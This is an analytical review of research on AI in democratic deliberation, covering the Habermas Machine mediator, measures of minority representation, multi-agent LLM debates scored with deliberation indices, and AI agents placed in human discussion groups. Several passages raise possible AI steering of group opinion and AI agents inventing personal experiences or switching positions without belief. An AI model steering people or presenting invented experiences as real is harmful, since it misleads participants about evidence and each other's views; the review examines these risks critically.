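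The members rate and rank the top few candidates, and the same method picks the winner from these real rankings. Each member then writes a private critique. Tom, for example, might complain that the statement ignores the evening buses. The models use the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques to produce revised statements, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

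Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model. The researchers fine-tuned the first to write good group statements and the second to predict people's rankings, using data from several rounds of the same procedure. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, report that this data came from 2,110 people recruited online, with over-65s underrepresented. They credit the high endorsement more to the simulated election than to the drafting. The Chinchilla version also did better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, though this doesn't show that a current model would need the same training.

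The researchers therefore trained the system to win endorsement and then used endorsement as a main measure of its success. This is a reasonable test of whether the training worked, but it makes other evidence of good deliberation more important.

### The comparison with human mediators

Of the project's 5,734 participants, only 439, in 75 groups, took part in the comparison with human mediators. One randomly chosen member of each group served as the mediator, received some training and wrote a statement based on the others' opinions. Mediators earned a generous bonus for each statement the group liked best. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. That is a modest advantage over amateurs, and the comparison left out the critique stage.

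The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Length affected people's ratings, but the machine's lead in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

A further 155 people from outside the groups rated the statements on nine qualities. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Only the difference in clarity would survive a strict correction for nine comparisons. Ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The article's summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, presumably because of the result about the writer's own opinion, though a statement can avoid the writer's opinion and still omit the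 minority's view.

There is better evidence that the critiques were useful. In three sets of groups, members chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. Members ranked the statements that used the critiques higher than those that didn't, so the critiques did improve the text in the members' judgment.

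### Whether groups became less divided

The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question. A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one, and 100 if it is unanimous. Agreement rose by 5.9 to 9.3 points in the three main sets of groups. The score rises by 40 when one member of the minority joins the majority, so a gain of eight points is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

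This index doesn't measure how strongly people feel. The score stays the same if Tom moves from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree", although he may have reconsidered a great deal, but it jumps if he moves from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree".

In another 75 groups, members rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and agreement did not change. This is good evidence that the statements had an effect beyond exposing members to each other's opinions. The article's summary says these members "directly exchanged views", but that overstates what happened. They did not discuss anything, so the experiment doesn't show how the machine compares with a live discussion. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so having a good statement may matter more than who writes it.

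Members reported no change in their view after 60.3% of discussions, yet after 66.6% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. Some may have endorsed the statement because it put what they already believed into better words.

To test the machine on a more representative sample, Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people with the help of the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies. The sample matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. Participants met online for three one-hour sessions in 2023 and considered nine questions, without expert testimony or fact-finding. Endorsement was about as high as before, and agreement rose again.

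Opinion also moved in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions, according to an exploratory analysis.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

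Such shifts could come from good arguments or from steering by the machine. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements leaned that way. They found no significant relationship (slope 0.11, p = 0.15), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.25, so some steering remains possible. The check would also miss steering if the machine gave every group the same argument. A better test would have compared these groups with others that considered the same nine questions without the machine. In the charity experiment, researchers detected steering only by comparing groups with and without a facilitator.

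### Minority views in the statement

To find out how much weight the machine gave to the minority, the researchers used another language model to turn each opinion and statement into a vector. They then gave each text a score for where it lay between agreeing and disagreeing with the position in question. They treated the score *s* of a group statement as a weighted average,

*s* = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*,

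where *a* is the minority's average score, *b* is the majority's, and *w* is the weight of the minority. If the minority averages −1 and the majority 1, a statement that scores 0.42 gives the minority a weight of 0.29, and one that scores 0.28 gives it 0.36.

In the experiments, the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its average weight in the first statements was 0.29, exactly proportional to its size. After the critiques, its average weight rose to 0.36, with a margin of error of about 0.06. The researchers suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority.

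However, the weight describes the statement's overall position, not its reasons. A lukewarm statement in favour of free buses could score 0.28 without mentioning the evening service, and a more enthusiastic one that set out Tom's concern in full could get the same score. The method is rough even as a measure of position, since the scores for people's opinions correlated at only 0.64 with the positions they had chosen in the survey.

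Larger groups may be harder to represent. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) audited 18 language models as summarisers of public opinion, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 but not the Habermas Machine. In the part of the audit on minority views, the models summarised 1,000 opinions about tariffs and 1,000 about how AI changes people's lives. A small model trained on human ratings then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person.

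People who believed their opinion differed from most Americans' got lower scores, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. A gap of 0.08 on the researchers' scale corresponds to about 0.64 points on the human raters' five-point scale. When the researchers divided people at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

They also looked for people with unusual reasons, such as someone who liked tariffs because they restart conversations about race. These people were underrepresented too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, and fewer than 10% of the people in either minority belonged to both. The Habermas Machine study counts only those on the smaller side of a question as the minority, so if Kim supports free buses for a reason nobody else has thought of, the machine could drop her reason without reducing the minority's weight.

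The size of these gaps is uncertain, because the scoring model's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48. The best general-purpose model reached only about 0.20. The audit also found that summaries improved as the number of opinions rose to about 100 and then stopped improving, so a mediator may not work well for thousands of people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest dividing a crowd of 1,000 into tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in stages. People could then check the statement at each stage.

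Under the Schulze voting method, three members of a group of five can choose a statement that the other two rank last. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes choosing only from the proportional veto core, the set of statements that no bloc of members can block, where a bloc's power to block is proportional to its size. A bloc of *k* members out of *n* can block a statement if they all prefer the same other statements to it, and those make up more than 1 − *k*/*n* of all the statements. For example, if there are four statements and two members of a group of five rank the same one last, they can block it, because they both prefer the other 75% and the threshold is 60%. One member alone could not, because the threshold would be 80%. If the AI mediator uses predicted rankings, this method protects the minority only if the model predicts their rankings correctly.

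Other researchers have measured representation without asking people to rate the statements. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compares statements from the Habermas Machine with ones written by Llama 3.1 8B in several ways. It estimates how badly a statement fits each member's opinion using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Each statement gets the score of the member whose opinion it fits worst, so a good fit for four members can't make up for a poor fit for the fifth.

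*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulates Swiss lawmakers with language models and groups them by viewpoint. It measures the share of a party's groups that an AI statement covers, then subtracts the share covered by the party's official press release. Across six parties and 12 projects put to national votes, the AI statements generally covered more, although they were limited to 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). Press releases are easy to beat on coverage, since parties usually write them to present a united front. Neither measure shows whether real people would feel that a statement represents them.

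### Whether endorsement shows shared reasoning

Suppose Kim, Omar and Tom all endorse the statement "Buses should be free for people on low incomes, and the evening service should continue." Kim would give it the same rating whether she had accepted Tom's argument about the evening buses, thought this was the best offer she would get, or just liked the wording.

Flechtner argues that groups can reach consensus without shared reasoning, and that people give the outputs of some systems, including the Habermas Machine, more weight than the evidence justifies. His evidence comes from discussions among language models, so it applies only partly to the Habermas Machine, where people supply the opinions and critiques and make the final choice.

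Palomo Hernández (2025) gives the fullest criticism of the Habermas Machine in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*. He points out that members only write opinions and evaluate statements alone, so they never have to defend a view or answer an objection. He argues that the machine takes people's preferences as given and combines them, whereas deliberation should help people form preferences through public argument. He is right about the procedure, but some members did change their positions, and the critiques improved the statements. He also objects that the machine adds up preferences in a utilitarian way, but this fits an earlier system from 2022 better. The Habermas Machine counts rankings, so it doesn't need to compare how strongly different people feel.

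Tessler and colleagues named the Habermas Machine after Habermas because, they wrote, he proposed that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández replies that Habermas required people to be open to agreement but not to reach it. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions what kind of agreement the machine produces. Habermas publicly distanced himself from the project in April 2025. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), he thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory. Google DeepMind responded that it did not intend to use his name for any future project or service.

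Tessler and colleagues defend the machine by arguing that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process even if they don't fully agree with it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues develop this reply by treating common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could therefore set out where the group agrees and disagrees, and serve as a proposal for further discussion or a vote.

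This is a good answer to the objection that the machine requires unanimity. It fits the endorsement measure less well, because the survey asked members whether they personally agreed with the statement. A member who thought the statement described a disagreement fairly would have had no obvious way to say so.

The Knight paper also reports that members usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They often said they had learned about other viewpoints. These answers are evidence against the idea that people simply gave in to the group, though people aren't always aware of such pressure.

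Its authors accept several limits, including that the machine does not check facts, and suggest adding expert evidence or an AI assistant that helps people find reliable information. A human facilitator could also use the machine to draft statements during an ordinary meeting, where members could argue about them face to face. That would answer much of Palomo Hernández's objection, but nobody has yet shown that the machine's results would carry over to such meetings.

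They also worry that in large groups, a system that aims for endorsement might produce bland statements. For example, almost everyone would endorse "We want good, affordable buses", but that wouldn't settle any disagreement. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes a later system in which AI agents speak for people and rank one another's proposals. Its builders admit to a similar problem, comparing their process to a popularity contest. *Habermolt* (2026) explains that such representatives are used because mediators like the Habermas Machine still require people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

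*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from the critics' work that people should also be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. Members of the Habermas Machine's groups could criticise the statement but could not see the model's predictions of how they would vote. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing people these predictions and letting them correct mistakes.

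### What the DQI and DRI could add

Coders could apply the DQI to three kinds of text from the Habermas Machine.

| Text | What coders could score | What the score would describe |
|---|---|---|
| Members' opinions | Justification and respect toward groups | How people reason before any exchange |
| Members' critiques | The same, plus respect toward counterarguments and constructive politics | How people respond to the machine's statement |
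| Group statements | Nearly every category | How the machine writes |

If Tom writes in his critique, "I could accept free travel for people on low incomes if the council guarantees the evening buses", he is proposing a compromise and should get a 2 for constructive politics. Respect toward counterarguments is harder to score, because Tom has read only the machine's version of Kim's argument. If the machine has distorted it, he may be replying politely to an argument that no participant made.

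The AI's group statements would probably score well, because a text meant to satisfy everyone will tend to acknowledge both sides and propose a compromise. Coders should keep those scores separate from the scores for participants' own reasoning. In Agora, people write the proposals themselves, so coders can score them as human reasoning.

Tessler and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could score the opinions and critiques without running a new experiment. But measures of equal participation would show very little, because the procedure asks each member for one opinion and one critique. Scudder's listening index would not work either, since members never hear from one another directly.

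No published study appears to have used the DRI with the human members of an AI-mediated group. Researchers can't calculate it from the existing surveys, which recorded only one position on each question.

A useful experiment would randomly assign groups to use the Habermas Machine, read each other's opinions, or hold a live discussion, and give them all the same DRI survey. Researchers should report agreement on considerations separately from agreement on policies. If Kim and Tom moved closer on the policy but still disagreed just as much about jobs and evening buses, the machine would have helped them settle without bringing their reasons closer together.

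## AI systems as participants in deliberation

Flechtner had groups of five language-model agents discuss topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated, such as whether to replace an old timber bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The agents spoke in random order for two rounds, and each could read everything said before its turn. Before and after the discussion, each agent answered the survey used to calculate the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). Members of the real assembly had answered the same survey.

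Flechtner ran 1,980 trials, five for each combination of 12 topics, 11 model set-ups and three experimental conditions. Nine set-ups used five copies of a single model (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 or Kimi K2 Thinking), with some models tested both with and without extended reasoning. The other two mixed models from different companies. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

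In a third of the runs, the agents took the survey twice without discussion. In another third, they received a basic prompt with only an instruction to deliberate with the other participants. In the rest, they received a "normative" prompt, which added instructions to be respectful, give reasons, consider the common good and avoid seeking "premature consensus".

| Measure | AI groups | Humans |
|---|---|---|
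| Average AQuA score | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI (95% interval) | 0.029 (−0.004 to 0.076) | 0.099 (0.026 to 0.196) |
| Average distance between members' answers before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in that distance | +0.26 | −1.21 |

The human AQuA score comes from the Europolis deliberative poll, and the other human figures come from 407 members of the 12 assemblies. The AI figures are for the normative prompt, except the AQuA score, which covers both prompts.

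### Speeches that score like human ones

The 0.04-point difference on AQuA, the automatic scorer trained on Facebook comments, narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.052). It was also only about a tenth of the typical spread among human contributions, so it hardly matters which group scored higher.

The comparison is probably biased in favor of the AI groups because the human text is transcribed speech, while AQuA was trained on written comments. AQuA also gives low scores to some remarks that keep a meeting going. The agents didn't need to make these remarks because the software assigned their turns.

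Flechtner also reports that AI scores varied far less than human scores, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13 compared with 0.43. However, the AI figure appears to describe averages for whole discussions, since the sample is 1,320 discussions, whereas the human sample is 910 separate contributions. An average of ten speeches varies less than a single speech, and averaging ten unrelated human contributions would give a standard deviation of about 0.43/√10 ≈ 0.14, almost the same as the AI figure. These numbers therefore don't show that AI speeches are more uniform than human ones.

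The transcripts are better evidence of uniformity. Flechtner found that agents were courteous and gave reasons, but rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually developing different parts of the same position. In the bus discussion, for example, one agent might explain how to fund free travel, another how to protect the evening service and a third how to inform passengers, without any of them asking whether the buses should be free.

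### A small gain in the DRI

With the normative prompt, discussion among the AI systems raised the DRI by 0.029 compared with runs without discussion. The gain in the human assemblies was about three times as large. With the basic prompt, the AI gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

Flechtner's paper is unclear about whether the 0.029 effect survives correction for multiple tests. Its table gives a p-value of 0.015 after the Holm correction, a standard adjustment for running several tests, but the text describes the effect as failing that correction "at the topic level". *Can LLMs deliberate?* (2026), which presents the same benchmark, gives an uncorrected p-value of 0.005 for the average effect across all topics. The Holm method multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three, which turns 0.005 into the 0.015 in Flechtner's table. The average effect therefore seems to survive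 the correction, while the effects for individual topics do not.

Even so, the gain might not carry over to other topics. The p-value tests only whether discussion made a difference on these 12 topics. Flechtner calculated the confidence interval by repeatedly redrawing the topics at random, so it shows how much the average depends on which topics he used. That interval includes zero. The bridge in Fremantle had by far the largest gain, about 0.24. If every topic counts equally, the average gain across the other 11 was only about 0.01.

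Flechtner suggests that discussion helps models with concrete, local questions but not with ethical ones, because the effect was negative for Swiss healthcare reform and for a policy on begging in Uppsala. This is plausible, since people disagree more about which considerations should matter when a question is ethical. But if the effects for individual topics are not significant after correction, the pattern is a hypothesis to test on new topics.

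The difference between AI and human groups is also uncertain. If the two estimates are independent, the gap of 0.07 has a margin of error of about 0.09. The human figure may include gains that did not come from discussion, whereas the change in runs without discussion is already subtracted from the AI figure. The assemblies had far more time than the AI groups, which had two rounds of speeches.

### Five copies of one model

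Flechtner set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most probable next word nearly every time. Five copies of a model with the same prompt should then give almost the same answers to the survey. Unsurprisingly, such a group has only a third of the diversity of a human assembly, and its diversity may come mostly from the randomness that remains at temperature zero.

Combining models from different companies raised the starting distance only to about 9.5, half the human level. This suggests that even different companies' models have similar views, perhaps because they learned from similar text.

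Members of human assemblies moved about 6% closer together during deliberation, while the agents moved about 4% further apart. Flechtner treats this as a reversal of the human pattern, but both changes are small. Agents that start out nearly alike have little room to converge. The agents' divergence would be meaningful only if agents that took the survey twice without a discussion did not also drift apart.

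The similarity also makes the small DRI gain harder to interpret, because near-copies may start with scores close to the maximum.

### Giving the agents different views

Flechtner gave every agent the same instructions, which is open to objection, so in a pilot with 60 discussions he gave each agent a persona based on the survey answers of real assembly members. For each topic, he divided the members into five clusters with similar views and found the five statements that most distinguished each cluster. A language model then described each cluster's viewpoint without mentioning age, gender or occupation. A description passed if a second model could recover at least three of the five statements from it, which took about six attempts per persona.

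One persona for the Fremantle debate considered the bridge irreplaceable, opposed any widening, and accepted higher maintenance costs. Another agent in the same group would hold a quite different view, so each group had a disagreement to discuss.

The personas raised the starting distance from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human average of 18.8. But the DRI did not improve. The estimated effect was −0.058 and not statistically significant (p = 0.456). Agreement on considerations rose by 0.066, close to the human figure, while agreement on policies hardly changed.

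Flechtner concludes that the agents adjusted their considerations to fit their policies, the opposite of what he thinks people do. His results don't support this very well. If the agents had changed their considerations to match their policies, the two should have become more consistent and the DRI should have risen. The pilot shows only that agents came to agree more about the considerations without agreeing more about what to do.

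The design may also have discouraged the agents from changing their minds. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to "adopt this viewpoint consistently" in both its speeches and its survey answers, so an agent that came to accept a wider bridge would arguably have been disobeying its instructions.

The groups were also more divided than a typical human group, because each of the five clusters got one agent regardless of its size. For the debate on Australia's energy future, the clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, so three of the five agents represented only five of the 29 members. A fairer test would assign personas in proportion to cluster size, and tell agents to start from a viewpoint but revise it if they hear a good argument.

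### Comparing single models with people

Flechtner also describes a 2025 study in which Kreia Umbelino and Veri gave DRI surveys to 54 language models. They compared the results with those of 526 people who had taken part in 24 deliberations on 19 topics. A single model has no group of its own, so the researchers compared its answers with those of the human participants in each deliberation. The average DRI score was 0.18 for the models and 0.34 for the humans, who scored higher in 19 of the 24 deliberations.

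However, humans consistently outperformed only 23 of the 54 models. The other 31, or 57%, were on a par with humans on average, but a model can be "on a par" merely because its scores vary too much across the 24 cases to establish a difference. Flechtner adds that humans scored unusually low in some of the cases where models did well.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the people had finished deliberating, while the models had not taken part in a discussion or read a transcript. The 0.18 measures how well an unprepared model fits into a group that has already worked out how its considerations and policies connect. Comparing the models with people before deliberation would show how much of the gap comes from deliberation. Newer models and those with extended reasoning did not reliably score higher, so a better model may not close the gap.

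### Monologues that score as well as debates

*Towards Deliberating Agents*, by Karanam, Jahanbakhsh and Koyejo, was an early attempt to score AI agents with the political scientists' index. It combined parts of the index with measures of how believable the agents were. Scoring well on the index can conflict with being believable, because real people often give incomplete reasons, and an agent that always gives complete ones may seem less human.

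*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test with newer models. In each group, six agents with Korean personas, three on each side of a policy question, debated for three rounds. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 35 debates among agents running on GPT-6-sol. The scores covered three indicators from the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) and an added one, reciprocity, which is whether a speech responds to others.

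The agents' debates looked fairly good overall. Reciprocity rose from 0.70 in the first round to 0.94 in the third on a scale from 0 to 1, but justification fell from 2.10 to 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. The agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and just under half of them changed sides.

The researchers then ran the same agents as "sealed monologues", in which each agent could see only its own earlier speeches. The monologues' scores for justification, the common good and respect were at least as high as those of the debates. For five of the six models, groups also ended up with nearly the same split of opinion, on average, as in the debates. For GPT-6-sol, hearing from the other agents changed the final split by about 0.32 agents per group beyond random variation, or roughly one agent in every three groups.

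Some of the remaining movement was instability. When the researchers asked GPT-6-sol agents the same question again without letting them speak, 16% of the answers changed. Human answers are unstable too, as the video group in Li and colleagues' experiment showed. Nobody has run a human version of the sealed monologue on these questions, so it isn't clear how much of the movement in a comparable human debate would depend on hearing others.

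The scores also failed to distinguish debates in which agents changed sides from those in which nobody did.

| Debates | Agents who changed sides | Justification (0–3) | Common good (0–2) | Respect (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some agents changed sides | 47% | 1.94 | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| No agent changed sides | 0% | 1.98 | 1.24 | 1.95 |

People can deliberate well without changing sides, so a high score in the second row is not necessarily a mistake. The monologues are a more serious problem, because their speakers had no one to listen to. A measure of reciprocity could in principle distinguish a monologue from a debate, but the original DQI does not include one.

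Jang and colleagues also found that GPT-6-sol rated the justifications in its own debates at 2.75, while the other judges rated them at 1.95. This large gap supports the worry that an AI coder may favour its own style, but it could also mean that GPT-6-sol rates everyone leniently. Having all three models score human speeches would show which explanation is right.

Jang and colleagues also found that, in all six models, far fewer agents changed sides when their starting position was restated in a single line. This may help explain why Flechtner's agents changed so little, since Flechtner's second survey showed each agent its own earlier answers. But the same prompt asked agents to update their answers in light of the discussion, so the net effect is hard to predict.

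*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that discussion among AI agents lost relevant facts and made their positions more uniform. Flechtner's agents instead diverged slightly, but they were already similar, so they had less room to converge than agents that start on opposite sides, as in the Korean debates. Most of the evenly split groups in those debates ended with a clear majority.

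Measures of the discussion itself can still be useful. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* measured engagement, responsiveness and how unequally agents influenced one another. These measures agreed with human judgements more closely than outcome measures did, such as whether the agents reached consensus. Tracking who influenced whom should detect parallel monologues better than scoring reasons and respect does.

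### Standing in for the public

Some scholars of deliberation want to use simulated discussions to complement human ones. A trainee facilitator could interrupt a simulated group, see how it responds, and try again from the same point. Governments could also run a simulation when they need a quick idea of how the public might respond to a policy.

To simulate public opinion, AI agents need to start with opinions that match the public's. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-6-sol 640 personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and compared their answers to eight policy questions with those in two national surveys. Within demographic groups, the share of personas choosing a given position differed from the share of survey respondents by an average of 29 percentage points. For instance, when given two options on balancing work and family, every persona favoured the same one, compared with 61%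 of real respondents.

The personas also got the differences between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons, they matched the direction of the human difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with ten ties. Personas given detailed life stories were no more accurate than those given basic demographic facts. The average gap for the eight questions was 31 points with the stories and 30 without them.

Jang and colleagues also tried to reproduce a real deliberative poll. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers created 498 agents from the records of people who answered the first survey, and had the agents debate in groups of six.

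| Share in favour of resuming construction | Real panel | Agents, across six models |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After deliberation | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

All six models ended with a majority against construction, while the real panel supported it. The models gave the real result when asked directly, and giving the plant a fictional name did not bring any of them much closer to the panel.

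This was a hard test because each agent had only five facts about its respondent, including party and occupation, and those don't determine a person's view of nuclear power. The real panel also spent three days hearing experts and asking questions. The failure still matters because anyone simulating a deliberation that hasn't happened yet would face the same problems and have no real result to check against.

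The agents also gave little weight to one another's arguments. Jang and colleagues showed them an argument against their current position and varied its supposed source. In every model, fewer agents switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no stated source. When it was attributed to the agent's own previous speech, 81% to 93% of agents switched.

This is also a problem for training facilitators. If agents often change their minds without hearing anyone else, a trainee could credit a good question for a change that would have happened anyway. Running the same simulation several times with and without the question would help show whether it had an effect. A simulation could still help trainees practice noticing an interruption or a missing reason, provided they don't treat its outcome as a prediction.

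Jang and colleagues suggest using AI discussions to bring out arguments for people to consider, but say they could not test whether those arguments reflect real social perspectives. Flechtner similarly accepts AI tools that translate, summarise information or prompt people to reflect, as long as people decide what counts as a good reason. Both positions fit the evidence, since an agent can produce a useful argument even if the agent is a poor guide to how many people believe it.

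### AI members in human groups

Experiments that put AI agents into human groups have mostly measured how people respond, not the quality of the AI's arguments. The largest recent example is *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026). In November 2026, 221 American students discussed Thanksgiving memories and traditions in nine online threads. Three threads had only human members, three had generic AI agents, and three had agents with personas based on Reddit users. After every two human comments, an AI agent had a chance to respond. The students knew that AI agents might take part, but no labels showed which comments came from AI.

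The share of participants who received no reply was 63% in the human threads, 27% with generic agents and 21% with personas. If these figures count AI replies, much of the drop may come from the AI replies themselves. If each person posted once and each AI comment answered a different person, regardless of whether anyone else had replied, half the participants would get a reply from an AI. The share without a reply would then fall from 63% to about 32%, even if people replied to each other as often as before. Counting only human replies would show whether the agents made people more responsive.

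The students' own comments are better evidence that the humans changed. The comments' average similarity in meaning fell from 0.40 without AI to between 0.30 and 0.31 with it, so the students covered a wider range of ideas. With only three threads per condition, one unusual early comment could shift the average a lot. But *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* reports an effect in the same direction, which makes the finding more credible.

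AI agents can apparently broaden a human discussion even though their own comments are repetitive. In simulations based on 120 Reddit threads, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-5.2 agents write the comments. Average similarity was 0.54 for generic agents, 0.46 for agents with personas, and 0.23 for the original human comments. The agents' comments were also more positive and less toxic than the human ones. A repetitive AI might still help by asking questions that prompt each person to respond differently, and the generic agents in the student threads asked more questions.

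Chakraborty and colleagues analysed the AI text for tone and variety but did not score it with the DQI. The index would not have worked well in the student threads because it scores demands about what a group should do, and a post recalling a family dinner contains no such demand.

The agents with personas more often shared "personal experiences", a problem for the later versions of the DQI that have a code for stories. If an AI member of the bus group described how its mother had missed three hospital appointments, a coder would record the story as if Kim had told it. But the AI has no mother, so the group would have gained false evidence. Researchers should exclude invented experiences from the score, or tell agents not to present them as real.

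In *Consensus or Diversity?*, an AI running on DeepSeek-V4 spoke for people missing from a discussion. The researchers built its personas from a Dutch climate survey of more than 12,000 people. Sixteen students, in four groups of four, discussed one policy with this AI and a second policy with an AI that summarised and looked for common ground. The chat paused every two and a half minutes so that the AI could post.

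With the AI that raised missing views, most groups' average opinion became more moderate. With the AI that sought common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. Students also rated the first AI higher for bringing in and balancing arguments (5.17 versus 3.98). However, four groups are too few to establish a difference, and the study had no condition without AI. The researchers call their findings descriptive.

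They also report results for a "Deliberative Quality Index", but these came from a questionnaire that asked students about the discussion. No coder scored the transcripts for justification or respect, and nobody scored the AI's speech. The name could easily lead readers to mistake these ratings for scores on the Discourse Quality Index (DQI).

Opinions may also spread differently in mixed groups than in human groups. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) arranged participants in networks of 25 and had them choose and revise statements on a polarising topic over eight rounds. Networks that were half human and half AI ended up less polarised than all-human or all-AI networks. The researchers describe this finding as preliminary, and it doesn't show that anyone reasoned better. People might have moved towards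 the middle because they heard a good argument or because half of their network kept repeating moderate statements.

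## Whether a high score means good deliberation when AI is involved

A high score on the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) describes a transcript. To conclude that the group deliberated well, a researcher has to make a short argument:

1. The transcript contains reasons and signs of respect.
2. People who give reasons and show respect have usually weighed the reasons on each side.
3. So this group weighed the reasons on each side.

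Coders can misread the transcript, but the bigger risk is assuming that people who justify their positions have considered others. Even among humans this is only a tendency, since a politician can justify a position at length without considering any other.

How much a high score proves depends on how much more common it is in groups that weigh reasons than in groups that don't. In terms of odds,

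odds after the score = odds before × *P*(high score | weighed reasons) / *P*(high score | did not).

Suppose 60% of human groups that weigh reasons score high, and 20% of those that don't. If a group is equally likely to be either kind, a high score raises the probability that it weighed reasons from 50% to 75%. If 95% of AI groups would score high whether or not they weigh reasons, the probability stays at 50%. These percentages are invented, but they show how a score that is good evidence about people could be useless for AI systems.

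### When reasons and courtesy come free

People need to make some effort to give reasons and show respect. Omar can't give a complete reason for helping passengers on low incomes without thinking of one, and he can't acknowledge Tom's point about the evening buses without reading it. Staying polite to someone annoying also takes effort. A language model produces reasons and courtesy by default, because developers train it on human writing and then on people's ratings of its answers.

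AI agents seem to show these signs even without an exchange. In the study by Jang and colleagues, the sealed monologues averaged 2.15 for justification, and the debates averaged 1.95. A defender of the score could reply that people also weigh reasons alone. The political theorist Robert Goodin calls this "deliberation within", and an agent that sets out both sides in a monologue might be doing something similar. In that case, the score would accurately measure each agent's deliberation and be misleading only about the group's.

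Other results from the same study make that reply less convincing. In debates where restating or arguing for a starting side had stopped every agent from changing position, 85% to 87% still gave reasons for both sides, compared with 61% where agents were free to change. In a related test, agents that opened by arguing for an assigned side never left it, but 47% did once the researchers hid the agents' own speeches from them. The other agents' arguments were still visible, so the agents' own earlier text had kept them from changing position.

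When the agents' positions weren't fixed, their starting views often had little effect on the outcome. In one set of debates about education and care, all six GPT-6-luna agents began by favouring a better school curriculum and ended by favouring more support for childcare, which was the answer the model usually gave when asked without a persona. A human group could also abandon a unanimous view, but it would be surprising if its new view so often matched the one a single outsider had held from the start.

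Raters also struggle to agree on how well AI speeches justify their demands. When two of the researchers scored 105 speeches, their kappa was only 0.19 for justification, compared with 0.64 for respect. Their average justification scores were 1.36 and 2.39. This may be because a fluent speech can seem to connect a reason to a demand without quite doing so.

The problem can also affect human messages if an AI helps to write them. Enríquez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Argyle and others in which a language model suggested rephrasings during discussions between political opponents. The suggestions improved mutual understanding without changing people's views on policy. But a coder who scored the rephrased messages for respect would partly be scoring wording that came from the model.

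### Whether the speaker means it

Bächtiger and colleagues list sincerity among the things the DQI fails to capture. Coders can at least assume that a human speaker has a real preference, even if the speaker hides it, but an AI participant may not have one.

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) shows how awkward this case is for standard theories. It defines a statement as honest if the speaker believes it, but its formal model cannot represent a speaker who believes neither the statement nor its opposite, a case the paper calls "bullshit". GPT-6-sol agents look rather like such speakers. In Jang and colleagues' test, 93% of them switched sides for an argument labelled as their own, but only 18% did so for the same argument labelled as another participant's.

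The best reply is that listeners can judge an argument without knowing whether the speaker believes it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that whether an utterance counts as communication depends partly on how people receive it, so a system without understanding or intentions can still contribute. If an AI says that hospital cleaners need the evening buses, Tom and Kim can check whether this is true and, if it is, use it.

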